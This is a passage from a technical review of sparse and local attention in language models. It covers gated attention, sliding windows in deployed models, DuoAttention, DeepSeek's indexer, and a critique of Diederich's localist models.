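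A few links in each layer can also add up to many routes through the whole network. The retrained GPT-2 has 0.07 links per token in each head, or about 0.86 per layer. If the links were spread evenly across the layers, each layer would multiply the number of routes into a position by 1.86, and 12 layers would produce about 1,700 routes in a text of 64 tokens. An uneven spread would lower that number, and some heads in the retrained model are almost inactive, but a late position could still easily contain information from most of the earlier words.

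That brings back the problem Meister and colleagues found, where sparse attention showed more clearly which positions a model used but often not which words mattered. Draye and colleagues avoid part of this problem by patching activations instead of reading importance from the weights. But their results measure circuit size, and a small circuit can still carry mixed information. Counting the paths into each position, as SPARTAN does, would directly measure how much mixing remains.

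### A different model from the original

An explanation of the sparse model would also explain the original if retraining had only removed unimportant links. Draye and colleagues checked this in GPT-2. On the indirect-object task and the task about years, 40 to 50% of the most important heads were the same in both models. They also compared each retrained head's open links with the same number of links in the corresponding original head, choosing those with the largest attention weights. Only 5 to 10% matched, compared with 2 to 5% for heads paired at random.

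The figure for links is very low, though it probably understates the similarity because many of the largest weights in the original model go to the attention sink and move little information. Draye and colleagues conclude that retraining reorganises the computation, and they say they never aimed to preserve the original circuits.

A model can learn to do without an attention link over hundreds of thousands of training steps even if it was using that link before. This makes it hard to accept the result as evidence that many attention patterns may be redundant noise, as Barez and colleagues, including Draye, suggest.

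The explanations can therefore be trusted only for the retrained model. That model has much smaller circuits than the original, but 2 to 5% higher perplexity, or somewhat more when compared with a model given further ordinary training. Someone who wants to understand the original can still use the retrained model as a source of hypotheses. It is a fairly good source because the 40 to 50% overlap in heads narrows down where to start patching in the original.

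It is also unclear whether the results hold for the long texts that people now give to language models. GPT-2 can process 1,024 tokens and OLMo-7B 2,048, but the retraining used sequences of 64 and 512 tokens, so neither model had to select from as many as a thousand.

In a preliminary test on texts of 8,192 tokens, Draye and colleagues further trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with and without the gates. The gated version kept about 0.4% of its links and did about as well as the other at finding a fact hidden in a long text (0.919 against 0.918) and a hidden passkey (0.922 against 0.925). But these tasks suit sparse attention, since a single link back to the right place may be enough. Tasks that combine many scattered facts would test it harder, and the researchers want it tested on tasks that need dense attention. At this length, 0.4% also still leaves at least 16 open links per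 token in each head.

Closing almost all the links does not make the model faster. It still has to multiply every query by every key to decide which gates to open, so it does slightly more computation than dense attention. Draye and colleagues' optimised code runs slightly slower than the standard code for ordinary attention. Other researchers add gates to make models faster. Gao, Guo and colleagues (2026) attach small learned gates to finished reasoning models in *Sparse Attention Adaptation for Long Reasoning*, so that writing long chains of reasoning takes less computation.

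## Sliding-window attention in deployed language models

Speed is also why many developers restrict attention before training begins. The sliding window is the most common such restriction and the most widely used form of positional locality. It lets a token attend only to itself and a fixed number of tokens just before it. Developers adopted it to save computation and memory, and whether it also makes a model easier to explain is a separate question.

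### The mask and its reach

A window of w tokens needs only a small change to the usual mask. For the token at position i, the mask keeps the score of position j if

0 ≤ i − j < w

and sets every other score to minus infinity. The window moves along with the token, unlike the fixed five-token blocks in some localist models.

The computation in dense attention grows with n², where n is the number of tokens, because it computes a score between each token and every earlier one. With a window of w tokens, the computation grows with n·w. In a text of 131,072 tokens, a dense head computes about 8.6 billion scores, even leaving out later tokens. A head with a window of 128 computes about 17 million, 512 times fewer. *Graphical einops* (2026) reports that real programs achieve 73 to 95% of the theoretical maximum speed-up in artificial tests.

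The window also saves memory. While generating text, a model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them. A dense layer has to keep all of them, but a windowed layer can discard any that have left the window.

Information can still travel further than w tokens, because each layer passes on what earlier layers have gathered. After one layer, a position can hold information from w tokens, and every further layer adds w − 1. The reach after L layers is therefore

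1 + L(w − 1)

With a window of w = 5 tokens and L = 3 layers, the reach is 13 tokens. Position 13 can attend to position 9 in layer 3, position 9 can attend to position 5 in layer 2, and position 5 can attend to position 1 in layer 1. The final vector at position 13 can therefore contain information from the first token.

This is a maximum, and information from the far end may have only a weak effect. Information from the first token can reach position 13 by only one route, which takes the longest possible step at every layer. Information from a token six places before position 13 can take 19 routes.

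OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has 18 windowed layers with w = 128. Together they reach 1 + 18 × 127 = 2,287 tokens, less than 2% of the 131,072 tokens the model can process. The model reaches the rest through 18 layers of dense attention, which developers call global layers.

### Windows in current models

*Kwai Summary Attention V2 Technical Report* (2026) traces sliding-window attention to Sparse Transformer, a 2019 design in which each token attended to a structured subset of positions. Longformer combined local windows with global attention in 2020, and Mistral 7B, a popular open language model, adopted sliding windows in 2023.

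Developers have since settled on mixing windowed and global layers, usually with more windowed layers than global ones. *Gemma 2* (2024) describes a Google model that alternates between the two, with a window of 4,096 tokens. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes the next version, which has five windowed layers for each global one and a window of 1,024 tokens. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes models that alternate evenly, as Gemma 2 does, but with a window of 128 tokens.

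The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka, in *Attention Mechanism Distribution*, counts 46 designs that mix local and global layers among 138 entries in a catalogue of language models. These are some of the mixes, with the reach of the local layers calculated from the formula above:

| Model | Window (tokens) | Local layers | Global layers | Reach of local layers alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
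| gpt-oss-120b (2025) | 128 | 18 | 18 | 2,287 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash (2026) | 128 | 39 | 9 | 4,954 |
| Gemma 4 31B (2026) | 1,024 | 50 | 10 | 51,151 |
| Beam (2026) | 512 | 43 | 9 | 21,974 |
| Marin Mochi (2026) | 2,048 | 36 | 12 | 73,693 |

The figures for MiMo-V2-Flash come from Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), and those for Gemma 4 31B from *Storing the Gemma 4 K=V Cache Once* (2026). Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model that the American company Reflection AI released in October, has 52 layers according to the company's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* gives Beam's split between local and global layers, as well as the figures for Marin Mochi. Smaller models may have smaller windows. For example, Gemma 4 E4B has a window of 512 tokens, according to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026).

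### Effects on memory, loss and recall

Sliding windows save a lot of memory. For a text of 32,768 tokens at 16-bit precision, the dimensions in *Storing the Gemma 4 K=V Cache Once* imply that the 50 local layers of Gemma 4 31B need about 0.8 GiB of cache, compared with 25 GiB if they had no window. The 10 global layers need 2.5 GiB, so a sixth of the layers take up three quarters of the cache.

Google DeepMind measured the effect in a model with 2 billion parameters and a text of about the same length. The cache added 60% to the memory the model itself required when all layers were global, but less than 15% when there were three local layers for each global one and the window was 1,024 tokens.

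Using sliding-window attention in most layers barely changed perplexity in Google DeepMind's tests, even with seven local layers for each global one, and the window could shrink considerably before perplexity rose. *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (2026) reports that windowed models did better than a similar model with dense attention at equal compute, though each version was trained only once.

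Perplexity is a weak test of long-range attention because nearby words are enough to predict most tokens. A model's average loss could stay almost the same even if it lost the ability to find a fact 20,000 tokens back.

Xiaomi tested recall directly. It trained several versions of a 32-billion-parameter model in the same way, one with only global layers and the others with mostly windowed ones, and ran them on tests with long texts:

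| Test | All layers global | Window of 128 | Window of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Infinite (long mathematical problems) | 12.3 | 17.3 | 17.2 |
| NoLiMa (finding facts without matching words) | 49.7 | 51.2 | 38.5 |
| RULER (mostly retrieval, 32,000 tokens) | 89.4 | 89.4 | 84.7 |
| MRCR (telling similar requests apart) | 32.5 | 34.4 | 19.6 |

The model with the smallest window did at least as well as the fully global one on every test, and averaged 46.3 on difficult reasoning problems, compared with 42.4 for the global model. Lack of access to tokens cannot explain the poor results with a window of 512, since that window includes every token in the smaller one. Xiaomi suggests that with a small window, only the global layers handle long-range dependencies, while with a larger one, the local layers also handle some of them, but poorly.

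That explanation is plausible but untested, and Xiaomi cautions that the results may depend on its model size, data and training. Other developers have continued to use windows of 512 to 2,048 tokens. The experiment is good evidence that small windows don't necessarily harm recall, but weaker evidence that smaller windows are better.

The small window worked well only after Xiaomi changed the softmax. Before the change, the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 57.3 with global attention to 54.9, probably because a windowed head loses its attention sink once the marker that opens the text has left its window. The change raised the score to 58.3.

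Xiaomi and OpenAI therefore add a learned number to each head's softmax, as if there were one more token with a score but no content. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the ordinary weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the extra score is 2, they become 0.40, 0.15 and 0.05, and the remaining 0.40 adds nothing to the head's output. A head can then move almost no information without needing a sink. Research on trained models had shown that heads need a way to do this, and that finding helped improve the architecture.

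Recall also depends on many things besides the window. In Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), Gemma 4 31B scores 66.4 on a 128,000-token version of MRCR, while Gemma 3 27B scores 13.5. Both models have windows of 1,024 tokens and five local layers for each global one. The newer model can write out its reasoning before it answers and differs in its training and global layers, so the gain must come from changes like these.

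### What the mask guarantees

In a windowed layer, no head can get information directly from a token outside the window. To explain what a head did at one position, a researcher can therefore ignore all tokens outside the window, for every input and without running ablations.

Sliding-window attention guarantees that a layer attends only to positions inside the window, but the vectors at those positions already contain information from earlier words. After Beam's first few local layers, a vector can contain information from well over a thousand tokens, and a single global layer then removes the limit on how far back that information can come from.

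Most of the links are also in the global layers when the text is long. In a text of about a million tokens, the last token has 22,016 possible links in Beam's 43 local layers and about 9.4 million in its nine global layers, counting one head per layer. The windows greatly reduce the computation needed to run the model, but more than 99% of the links that an explanation might have to cover are in layers without a window.

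A sliding-window mask limits which tokens a head can attend to, but not how the head spreads its weight within the window. Attention entropy can reach 7 bits in a window of 128 tokens and 10 bits in one of 1,024, the same maximum as dense attention over a text of that length.

A head can learn to concentrate its attention. *One Token, Many Lessons* (2026) examines small models that mix neighbouring keys over a window of four tokens. In one of them, the current token received an average weight of 0.62 and the previous token 0.32. This pattern came from training, since the mask would also have allowed an even spread.

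### Why a restriction can add expressive power

Li and Cotterell (2026), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers*, prove that under certain assumptions a model can gain from being unable to see most of the text. They study transformers that read a string of symbols and answer a yes-or-no question about it, such as whether it ends in "a". They ask which sets of strings a transformer can recognise at any length, depending on its masks.

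They answer it with temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences. Its operator P means "at some earlier position", and its operator Y means "at the position immediately before". Li and Cotterell had previously shown that transformers with only global attention recognise exactly the sets that formulas with P can define. They now prove that heads limited to the previous token correspond to Y, and that a mixture of both kinds corresponds to formulas with both operators:

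| Heads | Operators | Starts with "a" | Ends with "a" | Contains "ab" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All global | P | Yes | No | No |
| All limited to the previous token | Y | No | Yes | No |
| Both kinds | P and Y | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The global model fails on the last symbol because its scores depend only on content. In a long string, the final "a" may look just like hundreds of others, and at limited numerical precision the head cannot pick it out. A head limited to the previous token reads it directly, because the mask provides information about order that the scores lack. The fully local model, however, cannot reach the start of a long string.

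A mixed model can find "ab" in two steps. A local head marks every "b" that follows an "a", and a global head at the end checks whether any position has the mark. These two heads closely resemble the pair behind induction.

Three assumptions limit the result:

- The transformer computes with a fixed, finite set of numbers.
- It has no positional encoding, the extra information that tells most models where each token stands.
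- It can have as many layers as the task requires.

Under these assumptions, a window of one previous token is more powerful than any wider window. A head with a wider window can detect that an "a" occurred among the last four symbols, but not which of the four it was. Several one-token layers can replace one layer with a window of k previous tokens, but this may take up to k layers, so the wider window may be better in a model with a fixed number of layers. A suitable positional encoding removes the one-token window's advantage, because it lets a head pick out the previous token within a wider window.

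Small experiments matched the theory. Li and Cotterell trained transformers on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 500. Without positional encodings, mixed models with a one-token window were perfect on all six tasks that they can learn in theory, and no model was perfect on two tasks that they cannot. Adding either of two common positional encodings to the global models did not make up for the missing local heads.

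Li and Cotterell also trained models the size of GPT-2 small on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia text. Replacing half of the global heads with one-token heads lowered perplexity by 69.7, 15.2 or 11.5, depending on the positional encoding. Differences this large suggest that the global models learned poorly from so little text. Li and Cotterell describe the experiment as a sanity check and advise caution in interpreting it.

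The proof does not apply directly to deployed models, whose windows are much wider and whose local layers have positional encodings. It does fit a recent design choice in Beam and Marin Mochi, which use positional encodings in their local layers but not their global ones, so the local layers have to supply much of the information about word order.

A one-token window would also let researchers identify previous-token heads without searching, because a head with that window puts all its weight on the previous token for every input. They would still have to find out what those heads copy.

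### Retrieval heads and DuoAttention

The designs above assign whole layers to local or global attention before training. Researchers can also train a model normally, measure which heads need the whole text, and then restrict the others to nearby text. Wu and colleagues took a step towards this in 2024 by identifying "retrieval heads", a small share of heads that attend to relevant passages far back in the text.

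*DuoAttention* (Xiao, Tang and colleagues, 2024) identifies retrieval heads with a causal test instead of attention scores. It classifies a head as a retrieval head if restricting it to recent tokens and attention sinks significantly changes the model's output, and calls all other heads streaming heads. A head that attends to distant tokens but moves no important information from them is therefore a streaming head.

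Testing every combination of heads would take far too long, so they give each head a gate α between 0 and 1 and compute its output as

α × (output with full attention) + (1 − α) × (output with restricted attention)

All gates start at 1, and training adjusts them while the model's own parameters stay fixed. The loss penalises both differences from the original model's final vectors and the sum of the gates, so a gate stays high only if its head depends on distant tokens. After 2,000 steps, the researchers let the heads with the highest gates use full attention and permanently restrict the rest.

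The choice of training text matters because ordinary text seldom requires distant information. Xiao and colleagues hid ten random 32-word passkeys in long documents and measured the difference only where the model had to repeat them.

A Llama 2 model with full attention in only a quarter of its heads found a hidden sentence about as well as the original model. A Llama 3 model needed full attention in half its heads. Groups of heads in Llama 3 share their keys and values, so a single retrieval head probably forces its whole group to keep the full text. Limiting full attention to some of the heads reduced memory use by a factor of up to 2.55 in models without such sharing and up to 1.67 in models with it.

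These results show that many heads can do without distant tokens, at least for retrieval. But copying a passkey is a narrow task, and a head that helps combine scattered facts might get a low gate value. Xiao and colleagues partly address this by testing on LongBench, a more varied set of long-text tasks, where their method kept more accuracy than the alternatives they tried with the same memory.

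The same approach can help redesign a model that already has windows. *Extending Puzzle for Mixture-of-Experts Reasoning Models with Application to GPT-OSS Acceleration* (2026) scores the global layers of gpt-oss-120b by how well the model performs on long texts without them, then gives the most dispensable ones a window of 8,192 tokens. According to the paper, restricting every global layer usually causes a serious loss of quality.

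The usual division of local and long-range attention by layer does not closely match measurements on trained models. *ZigzagAttention* (2025) points out that DuoAttention is likely to find retrieval and streaming heads in the same layer. A model trained from the start with some layers entirely local must learn to place its long-range heads in the other layers, and Xiaomi's results suggest it can do so without much loss.

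### When the model selects the tokens

A sliding window excludes tokens by distance, so the reason for each exclusion is obvious. In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced another kind of sparse attention that selects tokens by content. The model can then attend to a distant passage with less computation than dense attention requires, but anyone explaining the result must also explain why the model selected those tokens.

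*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes the mechanism. A small component called the lightning indexer gives every earlier token a score, and the main attention then reads only the tokens with the highest scores. According to *IndexCache* (2026), it keeps 2,048. The score of token s at position t is

Iₜₛ = Σⱼ wₜⱼ × ReLU(qₜⱼ · kₛ)

where j runs over the indexer's own heads, w is a weight that depends on the current token, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. As *AttentionIndex* (2026) notes, the queries and keys in this formula are separate from those of the main attention.

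Suppose the indexer has two heads, with weights of 1 and 0.5 at "belong" in "The keys on the hall table belong to Anna". If the products for "keys" are 3 and −2, its score is 3, because the negative product counts as zero. If the products for "table" are 1 and 2, its score is 2. If the indexer kept only one of these two words, it would select "keys", and no attention head in that layer could attend from "belong" to "table", whatever its own query and key vectors.

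An ordinary analysis of attention weights could show how a head divided its attention among the selected tokens, but not why the indexer excluded the others. Researchers could try to split the indexer's scores into pairs of features, as Kamath and colleagues did for ordinary heads, since each product has the same form. They would also have to account for the ReLU, the changing weights and the fact that a token's selection depends on how many others score higher.

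Developers first train the indexer alone to imitate the model's dense attention, then train the whole model with token selection turned on. The indexer therefore learns which tokens receive large attention weights. The work on value vectors and sinks showed that these are not always the tokens that contribute most to the output.

The method produces edge sparsity without positional locality, but 2,048 links are still far too many to read. Computation still grows as n² because the indexer scores every earlier token, although each score takes much less compute than in full attention. To reduce this computation, some newer models reuse one layer's selection in other layers, so the reason for a link in one layer may lie in another layer's indexer.

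By November 2026, Raschka had counted 14 designs that use DeepSeek's method, some of which combine it with windows. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) adds a small sliding window and compresses the keys and values of several neighbouring tokens into one entry before selecting. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) uses only sliding windows in its first two layers and compressed selection in the other 38. In those 38 layers, a selected link leads to an entry that replaces several tokens, so an explanation must also cover what the entry kept from each token.

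## Localist language models that penalise attention across blocks

In a series of papers from late 2025, Joachim Diederich, a researcher in Brisbane, proposes dividing a text into blocks, such as phrases, and training a model to attend mostly within them. He wants to restrict attention so that people can understand it, whereas sliding windows restrict it to save computation.

Diederich (2025), in *Localist LLMs A Mathematical Framework for Dynamic Locality Control*, argues that post-hoc interpretability methods such as attention visualisation describe a trained model but cannot change how it works. By contrast, his localist models are meant to come with mathematical guarantees about where they attend, and with a "locality dial" that users can adjust while the model is running. A hospital might increase locality for a diagnosis that a regulator will check, and reduce it for summarising notes.

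Diederich calls these models localist, but his penalties are meant to produce block locality in attention. They do not give each concept its own unit or prevent the MLPs and the residual stream from storing features in superposition.

### The locality dial

The dial is the strength of a penalty that training adds to the prediction loss. Diederich has used two kinds of penalty, and the original one applies to the query and key weights:

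prediction loss + Σ αᵢ (‖W_Q,i‖ + ‖W_K,i‖) + β‖W_V‖²

Here W_Q,i and W_K,i are the parts of a head's query and key matrices that belong to block i, and αᵢ is the strength of the penalty on that block. The sum covers every block and every head, and the last term keeps the value weights small. The bars stand for the size of a matrix, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For example, a part with two weights, 3 and 4, has size 5, so with α = 0.1 it adds 0.5 to the loss.

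This kind of penalty can push all the weights in a part to exactly zero. It pushes with constant strength α however small the weights become, so a part stays nonzero only if it improves predictions enough to offset the penalty.

In a later experiment with GPT-2, Diederich penalised the attention weights themselves. The loss increases with the attention a token gives to tokens outside its own block, and the model can reduce this penalty by moving that attention into the token's own block.

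Block fidelity measures the effect of the penalty as the share of a word's attention that stays within its block. If "belong to Anna" is a block, and "Anna" gives 0.3 of its attention to those three words and 0.7 to the rest of the sentence, the block fidelity of "Anna" is 0.3. Block fidelity does not measure whether an explanation based on that attention is faithful.

### What the guarantee assumes

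*Localist LLMs with Recruitment Learning* (Diederich, 2025) contains the fullest version of the theory. Each block has a few representative tokens called anchors. The margin, δ, is the amount by which the lowest-scoring anchor in the correct block beats the highest-scoring anchor in any other block. Diederich derives a threshold for the penalty on block i:

λᵢ = 2LRσ√n / (τ(1 − ρ)) × exp(−δ/τ)

The number of tokens in the block is n, and τ is the temperature, the number that divides the scores before the softmax (√d in ordinary attention). The other symbols come from four assumptions:

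- A change in the model's output changes the loss by at most L times as much.
- Input vectors are no longer than R, and their variance within a block is at most σ² in any direction.
- The margin is at least δ, a positive number, for nearly all queries.
- The correlation between different blocks is at most ρ, which is less than 1.

According to the theorem, if every penalty reaches its threshold, then at any point where training converges, each head's query and key weights are zero outside a single block.

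Oddly, the formula gives a much lower penalty threshold for a strongly localist model than for a distributed one. For a strongly localist model, Diederich suggests δ = 2, τ = 0.1 and a penalty of at least 10. With L, R and σ set to 1, ρ to 0 and five tokens per block, the threshold is then about 0.0000001. For a distributed model, he suggests δ = 0.1 and τ = 1, which gives a threshold of about 4. The theorem therefore requires almost no penalty when the head already strongly prefers the right block, and a substantial one when it does not.

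Diederich's bound on how much attention can leave the correct block follows from the margin assumption alone, and the penalty does not appear in it. He therefore assumes much of what the penalty is supposed to achieve. He expects well-chosen anchors and adjustments during training to produce the margin, which may be right, but he reports no measured margins from the experiment he ran to test the theory.

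The proof also contains an error. Diederich simplifies his bound on how much of a token's attention can leave its block by dropping a factor for the number of tokens outside the block, and he uses the simplified bound to derive the threshold. For a text of 64 tokens, a block of five and a margin of five times the temperature, dropping this factor reduces the bound from 28% to less than 1%.

A more basic problem is that the theory assigns parts of the query and key matrices to token positions. In a transformer, their rows correspond to entries of the residual stream, and every token goes through the same matrices, so no rows belong to tokens 6 to 10. If training set five rows to zero, the head would ignore five entries of the vector at every position, and tokens 6 to 10 could still attend anywhere.

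Even a head whose query weights were all zero would attend outside a token's own block, because equal scores give equal attention. In a text of 64 tokens with no mask, a token in a five-token block would give that block 5/64 of its attention, or about 8%.

Diederich first describes the blocks as categories, such as entities or relations, but the theory in a later paper defines them as sets of positions in the text. The name of a disease might be the 7th word of one medical note and the 40th of another, so no fixed set of positions can stand for "diseases".

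Diederich proposes that a model could find its own blocks through an algorithm called recruitment. The algorithm selects tokens with unusually high attention entropy, groups those that attend to similar places, and adds a block if the expected fall in entropy is larger than the penalty for adding it. This penalty rises with the number of anchors and is at least 1.39 nats, or 2 bits, for a block with four anchors. Diederich also proves that recruitment must stop eventually, because entropy can't fall forever. The proof does not establish that the resulting blocks would mean anything to a reader.

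### The WikiText experiment

In *AILA First Experiments with Localist Language Models*, Diederich (2025) trained small transformers on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The models had two layers with three heads each and about 23 million parameters. With a vocabulary of 43,411 words and vectors of 256 numbers, the tables that convert words to vectors and back would account for about 22 million of those parameters, which would leave only about 1 million for the transformer layers.

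Each block was simply five consecutive tokens, with three to five anchors. A single number, λ, scaled all the penalties from 0 (fully distributed) to 1 (fully localist). Diederich measured entropy at eleven values of λ and prediction at five of them, for which he trained separate models. Each prediction result is an average of three runs. The third column below converts the entropy into the number of tokens that would give the same value if they shared the attention equally:

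| λ | Attention entropy (bits) | Equivalent number of tokens | Perplexity | Next-word accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 5.36 | 41 | 8.51 | 79.4% |
| 0.8 | 7.01 | 129 | 9.81 | 76.6% |
| 0.6 | 7.14 | 141 | 4.65 | 84.7% |
| 0.4 | 7.17 | 144 | 4.67 | 84.9% |
| 0 | 7.18 | 145 | 4.66 | 84.1% |

Diederich's main conclusion is that λ = 0.6 combines slightly better predictions than the distributed model with more interpretable attention. But the difference in perplexity is only 0.01, about a tenth of the variation between runs at each setting. The attention is also hardly more interpretable, since spreading it over 141 tokens instead of 145 would make no difference to a reader. Because λ = 0.6 barely changed the attention, it is unsurprising that perplexity barely changed either.

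At λ = 1, attention entropy fell by 1.82 bits, but attention was still spread as widely as if 41 tokens shared it equally, though each block had only five tokens.

Diederich says the measurements closely track his theoretical bounds. With three to five anchors, the main term of the entropy bound is 1.6 to 2.3 bits, far below 5.36 bits. The bound also has a term for attention that leaks out of the block, which depends on the unreported margin. With the smallest margin the theory allows, that term is about 5 bits, which takes the bound above 7 bits for a text of 64 tokens. Entropy over 64 tokens cannot exceed 6 bits, so a bound that loose would hold for any model.

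Diederich's fidelity scores are also hard to compare with the theory. They rise from 1.07 at λ = 0 to 5.40 at λ = 1, but he defines fidelity as a share of attention, which cannot exceed 1. He explains that he weighted the anchors by importance and summed the weights across blocks. The rising scores suggest that attention moved towards the anchors, but they don't measure how much of it went there.

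It is also unclear how much strong localism raises perplexity. Training stopped once perplexity on the validation text fell below 10. The model with λ = 0.8 stopped after four epochs (passes through the training text) and scored 9.81, while the distributed model trained for six. Some of the difference in their perplexity may come from when each run stopped, which could also explain why λ = 0.8 did worse than λ = 1.

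### Why 84% is too high

All five models predicted the next word implausibly well. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues measured how often a model's top guess was right on ordinary web text in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022). GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, was right 56% of the time, and people were right 29% of the time. Diederich used different text, but it is hard to believe that a two-layer model would get 84% on Wikipedia articles.

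The perplexities are just as surprising:

- In *Multiplicative LSTM for sequence modelling* (2016), a recurrent network reached 88.8 on WikiText-2, a collection about the size of Diederich's.
- *Characterizing Verbatim Short-Term Memory in Neural Language Models* (2022) reports 95.1 for a one-layer transformer, 60.1 for three layers and 40.6 for twelve, all trained on WikiText-103, which has about 50 times as much text.
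- *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) gives 18.65 and 18.30 for two stronger models on WikiText-103.

Diederich's distributed model scored 4.66, and differences in how researchers count tokens cannot explain such a low score. *Megatron-LM* (2019) divides the total loss by the number of words in the test text (245,566, close to the 249,691 tokens in Diederich's), even though its model reads the text as 270,329 word pieces. If Diederich's 4.66 were a score per word piece, the same conversion would raise it only to about 5.4.

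Diederich considers his results modest and writes that leading models achieve "near-zero perplexity". But perplexity can't fall below 1, the score of a model that gives every correct word a probability of 100%.

One possible explanation is that the model had no mask to stop tokens from attending to later words. With the usual mask, the first token can attend only to itself and the tenth to at most ten tokens. Averaged over a text of 200 tokens, the number Diederich sampled, the entropy could then be at most about 6.2 bits. In a text of 64 tokens, the sequence length he gives for his experiment, no token's entropy could exceed 6 bits. He measured 7.18. Unless the sampled tokens came from a much longer text, they must have been attending to later words. His formula for attention also does not include a mask.

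If the mask was also missing during training, the model could see the word it was supposed to predict, and copying that word is much easier than predicting it. This is only an inference from published figures, and there are other possible explanations, such as overlap between the training and test texts. But a missing mask would explain both the entropy and the accuracy. It would also mean that the perplexities in the table measure how much the penalty interferes with copying, and are therefore weak evidence of how much locality harms a real language model's performance.

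### Penalising later layers more

The GPT-2 experiment is more credible in this respect, because GPT-2 comes with a mask. Diederich fine-tuned the 124-million-parameter version on his own book, *The Psychology of Artificial Superintelligence*, and varied the strength of the penalty by layer:

λ(ℓ) = λmax (ℓ/L)^β

Here ℓ is the layer, counted from 0, and L is the last one (11 in GPT-2). A larger β concentrates the penalty in the final layers. With λmax = 1, the formula gives:

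| Layer | β = 1 | β = 4 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| 6 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 9 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Diederich's reasoning is that early layers need to combine information from the whole text, while late layers make the decisions that people want explained.

He also replaced most of the five-token blocks with semantic blocks, which group neighbouring tokens by the similarity of their vectors. Fixed blocks can cut a phrase in two. In "The keys on the hall table belong to Anna", they would separate "hall" from "table".

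| Model | Perplexity | Compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty (baseline) | 7.57 | |
| Semantic blocks, steepest schedule | 7.87 | 4% higher |
| Semantic blocks, same penalty in every layer | 9.27 | 22% higher |
| Fixed five-token blocks | about 49.5 | 6.5 times as high |

The gap between fixed and semantic blocks is large enough that the choice of blocks very probably matters. The size of the gap is less certain, because a model with five-token blocks and the steepest schedule reached 14.64 in another set of Diederich's runs. Longer blocks also make the penalty easier to satisfy, so a fair comparison would use random blocks of the same lengths as the semantic ones.

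The steep schedule may do less damage than a penalty of 1 in every layer mainly because its total penalty is a fifth as large, which is a simpler explanation than Diederich's. With β = 5, the penalties in the twelve layers add up to about 2.4, compared with 12. Training a model with a penalty of 0.2 in every layer would test this explanation.

Diederich supports steep schedules with a formula in which the information a layer keeps about the text is proportional to (1 − λ)². If this were right, a model with λ = 1 in every layer would keep no information about the text, but his own model with that setting had a perplexity of only 9.27.

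Under the steepest schedule, block fidelity rose only from 0.119 to 0.194, so tokens still gave about four fifths of their attention to other blocks. Attention entropy did not change, so a reader would face just as many links as before. The rise in perplexity was small, and would have been acceptable if attention had stayed within phrases.

In one sentence that Diederich works through, the trained model's last token gives 18.2% of its attention to its own block and 58.4% to the block that opens the sentence. This is far from the method's aim, which is shown in an illustration that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic, generated for him. There, the last token gives 91% of its attention to its own block.

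The 58.4% is more likely to reflect an attention sink than reliance on the subject of the sentence. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, found that the ordinary 124-million-parameter GPT-2 gives about 56% of its attention to the first position, averaged over most of its layers. The sink stayed when they erased the first token's identity and nearly vanished when they gave that token the second token's position signal. So GPT-2 attends to the first token because of its position, not its identity. The comparison is rough because the sink is weaker in the last layer. Running the unpenalised model on the same sentence would settle the question.

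Attention sinks are also a problem for the penalty. The first token lies outside every block except its own, so the penalty discourages idle heads from putting their surplus weight there. Gates like those of Draye and colleagues, or the extra softmax score in OpenAI's and Xiaomi's models, would let a head do nothing without attending across blocks.

### The claimed advantages over post-hoc methods

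Diederich claims four advantages for localist models: mathematical guarantees, faithful explanations, no extra cost for each explanation, and a dial that works after training.

The guarantees do not apply to the trained models. The proof has problems, and the theorem covers penalties on query and key weights, whereas the GPT-2 experiment penalised attention. That penalty was soft, and the model evidently still attended across blocks most of the time, with a block fidelity of 0.194. Only a hard mask, such as a sliding window's, would prevent this.

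Even perfect block fidelity would not make the explanations faithful. If "Anna" attended only to "belong to Anna" in the last layer, the vector at "belong" could still contain information about the keys and the table from earlier layers, where the steep schedule hardly penalises attention across blocks. The steep schedule's attention maps are therefore the least trustworthy, although it has the best perplexity. Pascual and colleagues' results for BERT suggest that the penalty needs to be strong in early layers as well, but the version with a strong penalty there raised perplexity by 22%.

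Diederich's evidence consists of entropy, fidelity and perplexity, none of which measures whether the model's predictions depend on the block that an attention map highlights. A researcher could test this directly by replacing the words outside that block, or patching in activations from another sentence, and checking whether the prediction changes.

Reading a localist model's attention takes no extra computation, as in any transformer, but training does. For a hypothetical model with a billion parameters, Diederich estimates that the penalties would add about 5% to the computation and 10 to 15% to the memory used in training. That would be well worth it if localist attention could replace attribution graphs, which take people hours to read. But with unchanged entropy, a person would still have to work through as many links as in an ordinary model.

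The claim about adjusting the dial after training is the most distinctive of the four, but his experiments did not test it. He trained a separate model for each setting he tested on WikiText, and a separate version of GPT-2 for each schedule. There is good reason to doubt that the adjustment would work, because the penalty is part of the training loss, which a finished model does not use to process text. Changing α after training would have no effect unless training resumed.

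The temperature, by contrast, does affect a running model. With scores of 2, 1 and 0 for the words of "Anna lost her", halving the temperature changes the weights from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. This lowers the entropy, but it favours whichever token already has the highest score. In GPT-2 that is often the first token, so lowering the temperature would strengthen the attention sink and could even reduce block fidelity. It would also change the model's predictions, so a user who lowered it to inspect an answer might get an explanation of a different answer.

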